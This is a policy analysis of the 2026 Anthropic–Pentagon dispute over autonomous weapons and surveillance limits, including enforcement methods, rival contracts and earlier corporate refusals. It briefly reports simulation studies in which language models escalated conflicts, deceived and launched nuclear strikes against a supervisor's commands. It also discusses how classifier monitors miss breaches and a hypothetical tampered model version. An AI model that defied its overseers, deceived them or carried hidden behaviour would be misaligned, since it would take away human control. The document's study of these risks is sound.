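The general law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The directive places these duties on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon.

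These rules restrict what an attack may do but do not expressly require a person to approve each attack. Critics argue that only a human can judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. The US government has not accepted that this argument rules out autonomous weapons, so a contract for "all lawful uses" would let the Pentagon put a model into an autonomous weapon that passed the Pentagon's own legal review.

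Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned for ethical reasons. In an earlier edition of the same briefing, it noted that international forums had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

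Delegates met in Geneva in the first week of March 2026, just after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treated the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, and urged governments to act. The experts' mandate led up to a review conference scheduled for November 2026.

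That conference could not have created a treaty that would bind the Pentagon by the end of the year. A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. For now, American autonomous weapons are limited by the general law of war, the Pentagon's own policy and what its suppliers refuse to provide.

### Anthropic's reliability argument

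Anthropic based its refusal on the limits of present models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay by a law professor (Abiri, 2026), quotes a TechCrunch report that the company "didn't believe it was ready to power fully autonomous weapons". This argument allows for a future model that is good enough, whereas someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person would object even if the machine made no mistakes.

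Basing the ban on reliability makes it easier for a military to accept in principle, since unreliable weapons can also kill the side that fires them. It also makes the ban less durable. As models improve, someone has to decide what error rate is acceptable, and whether to compare the model with a perfect record or with tired soldiers under fire. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model tends to fail. The Pentagon has its own test results, so each side has evidence that the other may lack.

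Some research supports caution about giving language models military authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews two sets of simulations in which models made decisions for governments or other institutions. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as national leaders who could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues later found catastrophic behaviour and deception in simulations with twelve newer models, including nuclear strikes launched in defiance of a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem.

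These experiments are only indirect evidence for Anthropic's position. They tested political and strategic decisions, whereas an autonomous drone has to tell an armed truck from an ambulance through smoke or from a bad angle. The models tested are also several generations old. The studies give good reason not to put a language model in charge of a crisis, but they do not show how often a current Claude model would choose the wrong target.

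The directive sets up a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's reply that law and policy already bar what Anthropic feared. The Pentagon could argue more convincingly that the directive requires rigorous testing, which a weapon built on an unreliable model should fail. Anthropic's ban would then only duplicate a judgment the government already makes with better knowledge of the battlefield.

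The strength of that narrower reply depends on the review process. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the public does not know how often the Pentagon has used that review. Testing may also get weaker, because Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its office of operational testing by two-thirds. If review and testing fail, a company's ban is a second safeguard, but only against misuse of that company's model.

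### Five uses of a model in war

The ban's reach depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a basic lack of agreement about the term. The court record describes Anthropic's ban as covering "lethal autonomous warfare", while the TechCrunch report describes weapons with no humans making the targeting and firing decisions. The table applies both descriptions, and the directive, to five possible uses of Claude.

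| Use | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Claude summarises intelligence | Does not apply, because this is not a weapon | Does not apply |
| Claude ranks targets and an officer approves each one | No senior review if the officer really selects the targets | Does not apply |
| The officer has only seconds to approve each target | Same rule, but the human judgment may be inadequate | Probably does not apply |
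| A drone uses Claude to pick and attack its own target | Senior review, unless waived | Applies |
| Claude controls a defence against incoming missiles | Autonomous, but usually exempt from senior review if supervised | Unclear |

Intelligence summaries are the easiest case, since Anthropic's military policy allowed them, but they can still affect who dies. If a summary wrongly describes a clinic as a command post, an officer may order a strike without seeing the original reports.

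A ranked target list is closer to a weapon, but the directive treats ranking as a normal function of semi-autonomous systems. It also focuses mainly on the weapon that carries out the attack. When a pilot bombs a building that software found, the aircraft and the bomb are not autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover much more targeting software. Anthropic's ban would still not apply as long as a person made the decision.

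The ban's weakest point is that it allows fast approval. An officer who approves a new target every ten seconds formally makes each decision but has no time to examine the evidence. The directive requires trained operators and displays they can readily understand, which helps, but it sets no minimum review time. Anthropic could have required the approving officer to see the evidence behind each recommendation. A fixed minimum time would be harder to defend, because troops under attack may have only seconds to respond.

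The ban clearly covers a drone that uses Claude to choose and attack a target. That design is unlikely, though, because large language models normally run on servers, and a drone that depends on a distant server becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio link. Claude would more plausibly direct many drones from a headquarters. For example, an officer might order the system to stop military vehicles from crossing a bridge, and Claude would then assign drones to attack particular trucks. The officer would have chosen the type of target but not the individual trucks, so the directive would probably classify the system as an autonomous weapon, and Anthropic's ban should apply too.

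A weapons engineer might also use Claude to write or test targeting code for a drone that does not run Claude. A ban on using Claude "for" autonomous warfare could cover that work, or only what the model does in battle. This ambiguity is large because the company's models write a great deal of software.

Missile defence causes the opposite problem, because the ban may cover something few people object to. Ships have carried automatic guns such as the Phalanx for decades, since a crew may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. These guns select and fire at targets, so they are autonomous under the directive. But they normally destroy missiles rather than people, so the word "lethal" may exclude them from Anthropic's ban. The Pentagon's complaint about having to telephone the company for an exception is strongest here. Nobody can negotiate an exception while a missile is on its way, so a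 workable ban has to settle in advance whether it covers missile defence.

### Claude, Maven and the war with Iran

Abiri collects press accounts from the first two weeks of the war with Iran, when the US military used a language model in targeting work. The Wall Street Journal reported that US strikes used Anthropic's technology within hours of the president's 27 February ban. By several accounts, Claude was the main AI tool at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East. Staff used it through Palantir's Maven Smart System to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on 12 March that the company was still using Claude.

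Many of these accounts relied on unnamed sources, but Karp's statement supports their central point that Claude remained in Palantir's software. The accounts do not show what Claude contributed to any particular strike or how carefully officers checked its work. If people chose the targets, all three reported uses were within Anthropic's terms, as was Claude's reported use in the earlier operation in Venezuela.

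Court filings in June disclosed that a government version of xAI's Grok had also run inside Maven during the campaign. In the filings, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, an average of one target every 2.9 minutes.

The figure does not show that anyone rushed. If a single team approved every target in turn, it had less than three minutes for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly an hour for each, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. The public does not know how many people approved targets or how long they took. Those two numbers would be a better measure of human control than the fact that a human was involved.

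The same figures show why Anthropic's reliability argument also applies to uses that the company allowed. If a model wrongly identified 1% of 2,000 proposed targets, it would propose 20 wrong targets in four days. Officers who caught nine out of ten errors would still approve two wrong targets, and officers who approved everything would approve all 20. Human approval makes an unreliable model safer only to the extent that people find its mistakes, but the ban sets no standard for how well they must check.

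The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is the deadliest known example of what the ban may not cover. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful US attack that killed 156 people, including 120 children. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

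Amodei's answer confirms how narrow the ban is. The ban restricts who or what decides to kill, but not the result, so a model could contribute to a disastrous strike without breaching Anthropic's terms. His answer does not establish that Claude played any part in the attack, and he was not judging the attack to be lawful. The law of war would apply whichever software the military used.

### Weapons that do not need a language model

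Even a perfectly worded ban would not affect most autonomous weapons, because they do not depend on Claude or its competitors. The US military was developing them in the 1980s, when an early version of the Tomahawk missile could have attacked Soviet ships without direct human control. Modern drones and missiles often use smaller programs that recognise objects in camera, radar or infrared data. These programs can run on the weapon itself, respond quickly and keep working without a radio link.

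Defence contractors build this software or buy it from specialist suppliers. Fujimoto and Benz cite companies such as Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software. The industry also sells command programs that assign tasks to drones automatically. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all imposed the same ban, the Pentagon could still buy a drone that selected its own targets using another company's software. It would affect such a weapon more directly if the company that makes the recognition software refused to supply it, as Google's 2018 withdrawal affected Project Maven, a programme that analysed drone footage.

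Anthropic's weapons ban is therefore likely to matter less than its surveillance ban. Language models are unusually well suited to reading the mixed records of millions of people, but not to steering a drone towards a vehicle. This difference may shrink as contractors add language models to their command software, which Fujimoto and Benz consider likely. A model that interprets a commander's order, divides the work among hundreds of drones and changes the plan as the battle develops would be much harder to replace with a simple recognition program. Anthropic's ban would forbid this use if the model also chose the targets.

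## How a restriction is enforced once the military has the model

Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic could not see or stop a forbidden use. These networks have no connection to the public internet, and only people with security clearances may work on them. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, tried to avoid the same problem by keeping more control over how its models run.

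A company can try to enforce a usage restriction in six ways. It can write contract terms, train the model to refuse, monitor prompts automatically, control where the model runs, place its own staff with the customer, or withdraw the service or withhold the next version.

### Contract wording

A contract term gives a company the right to object to a forbidden use, but no way to detect one. According to the undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual, and the company could not see users' prompts. A partner such as Palantir, or the Pentagon itself, would have been the first to know of a breach, and neither had much reason to report it.

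Terms can still prevent some uses, because contractors often check them before they build something. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies in 2025, refusing to make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The restriction worked without any monitoring in these cases, but only because the contractors asked first.

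A restriction is much harder to enforce against a customer that does not ask permission. To prove a breach, Anthropic would need evidence it could not obtain, and the government can ask a court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. Ending the contract is simpler, and OpenAI names this as its remedy, but the company then loses the revenue and the customer can switch to a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) told the appeals court that the company had never tried to use its policy to exert "authority, control, or command" over customers. That was meant to reassure the judges, but it also means that nobody knows how well the policy would have worked in a real breach.

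### Trained refusals

A model trained to refuse certain requests can still refuse them on a classified network, even when the company can't see how it is being used. The September opinion of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes two layers of this training. Anthropic has blocked Claude from performing specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The court noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

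The best-documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic gave Claude Gov different guardrails, partly because the commercial version may refuse to work with classified material. Claude Gov also went through safety training, so it might still refuse a request to profile a city's residents, but Anthropic could not count on that.

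A model can judge a request only by the information it receives. If an analyst uploads a file of phone locations and asks where each phone spends the night, Claude may recognise the streets of Cleveland, but it cannot tell whether a judge approved the search or where the agency got the file. If the analyst's software sends one phone's locations at a time, each request looks like an ordinary enquiry about one suspect. The weapons ban raises the same difficulty, because Claude cannot reliably tell whether an officer will review the target it has just recommended.

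Anthropic could train the model to be more suspicious, but the model would also refuse more legitimate work. The Pentagon would probably notice the change too. Pentagon testers and the cloud providers try each new model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. They could reject a version that refused something they wanted. A trained refusal is therefore most likely to remain in the model the military uses if nobody thought to test the use it covers.

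Such a refusal would also be unexpected, and unexpected refusals worry soldiers most. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), one of a senior official's complaints was that Claude might unexpectedly block certain applications.

### Automatic monitoring

Monitoring usually relies on classifiers, programs that score prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use. Anthropic says it cannot read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records, and that it cannot operate or access any other monitoring system once the military is using the model. A Pentagon auditor might use the scores to check the department's conduct, but Anthropic could not learn of forbidden use from them.

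Reading the scores would not be enough anyway, because someone with the right clearance would have to check which alerts were real. Suppose military users send a million prompts a day and 100 of them serve a forbidden purpose. A monitor that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alerts would be real. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alerts but miss more breaches.

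Mass surveillance is particularly hard to catch by checking individual prompts, because each one can look ordinary. Summarising one person's travel is a routine request that becomes mass surveillance when it is repeated for ten million people. To detect this, a monitor would have to count how many Americans a system had profiled across all users and programmes. OpenAI's public description of its safeguards mentions classifiers but no such count.

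### Where the model runs

When a company runs a model on its own servers, every prompt passes through them, so the company can read the prompts, block some of them and cut off a customer. It can no longer do any of this once it gives the customer a copy of the model.

Claude also ran in a cloud, which Albergotti identifies as Amazon's Top Secret Cloud, but Anthropic did not control it. A "cloud" is a type of data centre, whoever controls it.

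OpenAI has promised a "cloud-only" deployment. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company will run its own "safety stack", meaning its classifiers and other safeguards, alongside the model, and will not put models on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that this lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon is respecting the limits. However, Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, citing The New York Times, noted that when OpenAI signed, it was not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. OpenAI therefore still had to put the safeguards in place.

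The company also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons from the cloud. This is right for a drone that has to work without a radio link, but in the more plausible design, a headquarters system that assigns targets to many drones could use a model on a distant server.

### Company staff on site

OpenAI's agreement also provides for engineers with security clearances to work with the government, and for cleared safety researchers to stay "in the loop". These people can notice things that a classifier misses. For example, an engineer who helps an intelligence team load a new dataset may learn where the data came from and what the team hopes to do with it, which would help show whether the team was breaking the surveillance limit.

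It is less clear what the engineer could do next. OpenAI's public account does not specify whether its staff may read users' prompts or halt a task. A clearance alone does not give anyone access to a particular programme, because the government also decides who needs to know about it. Anthropic's staff had Top Secret clearances, but the company could not directly see how the military used Claude.

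Secrecy rules also limit whom an engineer can tell. An engineer who found a breach could go to the department's lawyers or its inspector general, and perhaps to cleared colleagues at OpenAI. Telling a reporter, or an executive without clearance, could be a crime. The company's leaders might therefore have to decide whether to end a contract without hearing what the breach was.

### Withdrawing the service or the next version

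A company that hosts its own service can switch it off, as Microsoft did for part of an Israeli military unit's work in 2025. Albergotti cites Elon Musk, who reportedly cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network during a military operation. Pentagon officials feared that Anthropic could do the same. Michael warned in his March memorandum on the company that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

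Anthropic could not have done this, because it undisputedly cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March, but his declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later told the district court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

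The new argument was better supported, because Anthropic does train every version of Claude. In April the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether and how the company could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic answered that it could influence them "only prior to operational deployment". That influence is still considerable, because training affects what Claude refuses, how it handles doubtful requests and what it treats as important.

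Testing reduces this influence but cannot eliminate it. Testers can try only a sample of the situations in which a model will be used, and they cannot read its tendencies from the billions of numbers inside it. A determined company might therefore be able to hide something. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had done so, although the department was auditing its existing Anthropic software for tampering. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The two courts drew opposite legal conclusions about the risk.

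Secret tampering would be sabotage, and no defender of usage restrictions proposes it. The legitimate form of this influence is bargaining. Anthropic could announce that its next military model would refuse to build profiles in bulk, or that it would supply the model only on the old terms. The Pentagon could then accept or decline the offer. Refusing to supply a new version works slowly, though, because the old model keeps running.

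In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) look at the same problem from the government's side. They worry that suppliers can shape military decisions by building in refusals, changing versions or threatening to leave. They recommend that the state keep the right to stay on an old version or go back to one, write its own rules for what the system may do, and design its software so that it can swap models. The paper is a conceptual design and reports no experiments, but much of the advice is practical. A government that followed it would lose only some quality if a supplier held back a new model.

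The loss of quality could still matter. The government talked with Anthropic about using Mythos while fighting the company in court, which suggests that a company with a much better model has some bargaining power even after being blacklisted.

### Two designs compared

Anthropic wanted its two prohibitions to apply even when the law allowed the use. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and added references to existing law and technical safeguards that it would run itself.

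| | What Anthropic sought or had | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Everything lawful except two prohibited uses | All lawful purposes, subject to stated limits |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
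| Where the model runs | Platforms that Anthropic does not control | Cloud only, with OpenAI's safeguards |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Company staff | No role in deployment after delivery | Cleared engineers and researchers |

The weapons clause is the weaker part of OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI announced a "red line" against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published on 28 February applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack, a government lawyer could argue that the clause forbids very little. The contract also refers to testing that Directive 3000.09 already required the Pentagon to do.

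OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. This would be an advantage over an ordinary lawful-use clause, especially since the president ordered a rewrite of the directive in June. The published wording only partly supports this claim. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but elsewhere refers to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives", which could mean whatever is in force when someone uses the model.

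The original surveillance clause had similar gaps. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so even a loose internal rule might have counted as a constraint. The Pentagon's manual treats data for sale as publicly available, so Pentagon lawyers could have argued that location data sold by a broker was not private information.

OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement on 2 March to prohibit the deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of U.S. persons, including with personal data the government has bought. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

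On paper, this clause is in some ways stricter than Anthropic's ban. It names purchased data, which the Pentagon reportedly refused to put off limits for Anthropic. It also leaves out the word "mass", so it could cover an analyst who used the model to follow a single journalist, which Anthropic's ban probably would not. Its main weakness is the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An agency that searched a worldwide advertising dataset for a foreign officer could claim that any Americans in it were there by accident. The clause also begins "consistent with applicable laws", which a lawyer might read as allowing any legal surveillance.

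In an internal memo dated 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and much of the messaging around it "straight up lies". He wrote the memo before OpenAI published its contract language and before the March amendment, so he was not judging the final text.

OpenAI defended its agreement by saying it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also argued that other labs had reduced their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record largely supports this second claim for Claude Gov. OpenAI's design at least gives the company a chance of noticing a breach.

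Whether OpenAI can enforce its restrictions depends on how its arrangement with the Pentagon works in practice, which outsiders cannot check. Brianna Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that OpenAI and the Pentagon have not released the full contract, which they negotiated quickly, behind closed doors and without oversight by Congress. She argues that such contracts cannot replace proper rules for military AI. The published excerpts leave unclear what happens if OpenAI's safeguards block a lawful use. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards, but the Pentagon has a right to use the system for all lawful purposes, so either side could accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

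Google's April agreement for classified work settles that conflict in the government's favour. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the company for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If these reports are accurate, Google may still be able to advise the Pentagon, but it has given up the power to make the Pentagon comply.

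### How a company learns of a use

The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026 showed that a supplier may know little about how its model is used. According to two sources in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), the military used Claude during the raid as well as in the preparations. Axios could not establish what Claude did. Albergotti reported that Claude appeared on the screens of officials following the operation, but judged that it played no meaningful part in seizing Maduro.

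Albergotti also gives the fullest account of what happened next, based largely on a senior Pentagon official. An Anthropic official brought up the raid at one of the company's regular check-ins with Palantir. A senior Palantir executive took the remarks as disapproval, was alarmed, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false and said it had discussed only "strictly technical matters" with its partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael repeated the Pentagon's version in March.

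In the court record, Michael complains that an Anthropic executive questioned one military use of Claude. This appears to be the same incident, though the operation's name does not appear in the record. The district court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or its morality. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use.

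Even so, officials reacted severely. A senior administration official told Axios that the Pentagon would re-evaluate the partnership because the question suggested that Anthropic "might not approve". Another official told Fox News that the department might make all its suppliers certify that they did not use Anthropic's models. Michael's March memorandum listed the questioning among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. The D.C. Circuit later described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

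The officials' concern had some basis. A supplier that asks about one raid may object to the next, and planners do not want to lose a tool in the middle of an operation. But a company that cannot see prompts has few ways other than asking to check whether its restrictions are being followed. Anthropic had to rely on its partners for information, and Palantir had far more to lose by upsetting the Pentagon than by upsetting Anthropic. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its policy in every case, but that confidence must have rested mostly on what others told the company.

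Other suppliers will have noticed that the company suffered for asking the question, so those that want to keep their military contracts now have a good reason not to ask it.

### Could outsiders detect a breach?

Outsiders can learn little from official disclosures. US agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Government auditors have found even the civilian inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

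*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) tests an indirect way to detect government AI use. The study ran 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text is AI-written. The program flagged almost nothing in the baseline documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available. By early 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average share of flagged text was about 5% in the American documents and 7% in the Chinese ones.

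Among the American sources, *Military Review*, an Army journal, had the highest share of AI writing in 2026, at about 10%. News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, came next at 8%, but that figure was based on 13 documents and its margin of error included zero. Releases from the White House science office and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, showed no sign of AI writing.

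The method is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it does not depend on what an agency chooses to disclose. But it measures how people write documents for publication, and evidence that an agency had breached either ban would be in classified files. It also cannot yet identify which company's model wrote a passage. If it could, researchers might catch an agency using a model it claimed to have dropped, but they still would not know what else the agency did with it. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that AI detectors make mistakes and that people can evade them, and they suggest using the scores to decide where to look more closely.

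For classified work, outsiders depend mostly on leaks and lawsuits. These can reveal that the military used a model, as the Venezuela reports and the court filings about Grok did. They are much less likely to reveal whether officers checked the targets or whose data an analyst searched, the kind of details that would determine whether a restriction was breached. The logs that Wei and Shu want governments to keep would record the prompts, the model version and each human intervention. They would be the best evidence of a breach, but they would belong to the department suspected of it.

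## What governments did after a company refused

A government that loses one supplier can usually hire another. Critics of usage restrictions argue that a refusal therefore only moves the work elsewhere, and five disputes from the past 25 years largely support this. None of the five refusals is known to have ended the activity the company refused to support. Some caused the government much more trouble than others, mostly because the company was hard to replace.

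| Company | What it refused | What the government did | How long that took | Did the activity go on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001–2004 | Customers' call records without a court order | Collected records from other phone companies | No known delay | Yes, until 2015 |
| Apple, 2016 | Software to help unlock an iPhone | Paid someone else to break in | 41 days after the court order | Yes, for that phone |
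| Google, 2018 | A new contract for Project Maven | Gave the work to other contractors | Google gave about nine months' notice | Yes, and it grew |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Cloud and AI services for an Israeli intelligence unit | Reportedly moved the data | Days | Probably |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of Claude without the two restrictions | Replaced Claude | About seven months | Military AI use did; neither forbidden use is publicly known |

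These cases probably make refusals look weaker than they are. Disputes become public when a government wants something badly enough to fight for it. If an agency drops an idea because a supplier quietly refuses, outsiders are unlikely to hear about it. Anthropic's refusal to work with the contractors it turned away in 2025 may be an example.

### Qwest's records and Apple's software

Qwest was the main local phone company in much of the American West. According to a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, then its chief executive, the government asked for access to customers' phone records in autumn 2001. Nacchio asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority, learned that it had neither, and refused. Talks continued under the next chief executive until Qwest ended them in late 2004. The public learned of the refusal in May 2006, when USA Today reported that the NSA had been building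 a database of Americans' calls with the help of other phone companies.

Qwest's refusal kept the NSA from getting records of calls between two Qwest customers, because nobody else had them. But a call from a Qwest customer to someone on a cooperating network would also appear in the other company's records, and the NSA's programme went ahead without Qwest. Qwest kept its refusal secret for years, so the refusal did not expose the programme.

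The government later made such refusals harder. From 2006 the NSA collected phone records in bulk under secret court orders, which companies had to obey. In 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance, which removed one of the main reasons to refuse. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the phone records programme, Congress passed a law that ended it in November 2015.

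Apple's refusal was public from the start. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone, which could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this protection so that the FBI could try every passcode. Only Apple could easily do this, because iPhones run only system software that Apple has digitally signed. Apple asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the software would endanger other customers' phones.

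The government told the court on 21 March, the day before the hearing, that an outside party had shown it another way to get into the phone. A week later it announced that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. It paid about $1 million, according to public estimates. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not fully explored its options before going to court, and that an outside company had already been close to a solution.

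Apple therefore delayed the search of one phone by about six weeks and made it more expensive. Apple never had to write the software, and the government never got a ruling that would have helped it demand the same for other phones. Those two results probably mattered more to Apple's customers than keeping the FBI out of one dead man's phone would have. The public also heard both sides before a court had settled the matter, which was impossible in Qwest's case because its refusal was secret.

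### The work that Google and Microsoft gave up

Google's contribution to Project Maven was easier to replace. The company had supplied software that picked out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and on 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google published a set of AI principles a week later.

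The Pentagon had about nine months to find other contractors, and Palantir became the most important of them. There is no sign that the change delayed Maven for long. The programme grew into the Maven Smart System, the software in which the military used Claude during the war with Iran. By March 2026 Palantir's Maven-related contracts had a potential value of more than $1 billion, according to Reuters reporting in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Google's employees brought a little-known programme to wide public attention and kept their company out of it for several years, but they did not stop the military from using AI to find targets.

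Microsoft gave no such notice when it withdrew services from part of the Israeli military, but that customer had already begun to leave. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened an inquiry, and on 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

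By then the Guardian's sources believed the move was mostly complete. The paper reported that the unit had taken the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of a data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. If so, the surveillance could continue with little interruption, because large-scale storage is a standard product and a customer with enough money and a few days' warning can copy its files.

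Journalists also exposed this case. Microsoft had promised its customers not to look at their content, so its inquiry relied on business records such as contracts and emails. Its decision confirmed part of the story and showed other customers that a large cloud company would withdraw services from a military on these grounds. But Microsoft acted 50 days after the report, too late to take the unit by surprise.

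### Why Claude was harder to replace

Claude was harder to replace than Google's software or Microsoft's storage, because the Pentagon had almost nothing similar on its classified networks. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, a Defense One report from late February 2026, attributed this partly to Amazon Web Services, which supplied the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud. A defence official said Anthropic's tools were the easiest to run there. Google ran its Gemini model on its own cloud, xAI worked with Oracle, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft.

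People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might need three months, or possibly a year or longer, to get an equally powerful tool onto those networks. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacements behaved as expected. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

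The first weeks were as awkward as these people had predicted. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). An official told Reuters that staff were using Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude used to handle. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and one source expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

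Some staff were slow to comply. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, expecting the two sides to settle within the six months. An IT contractor complained that the department had only just got its operators comfortable with AI, and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These sources were anonymous, and people who have just learned a tool tend to dislike losing it, but several described the same problems.

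Anthropic could have made the change even harder, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wanted one. President Trump had also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. The military could therefore keep using Claude in a war while preparing to do without it.

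### Who took over, and on what terms

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the ban. It had to amend the terms days later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Michael also brought xAI onto classified networks and tried to add Google. "I want all of them," he said on a podcast in early March, according to Fortune (2026).

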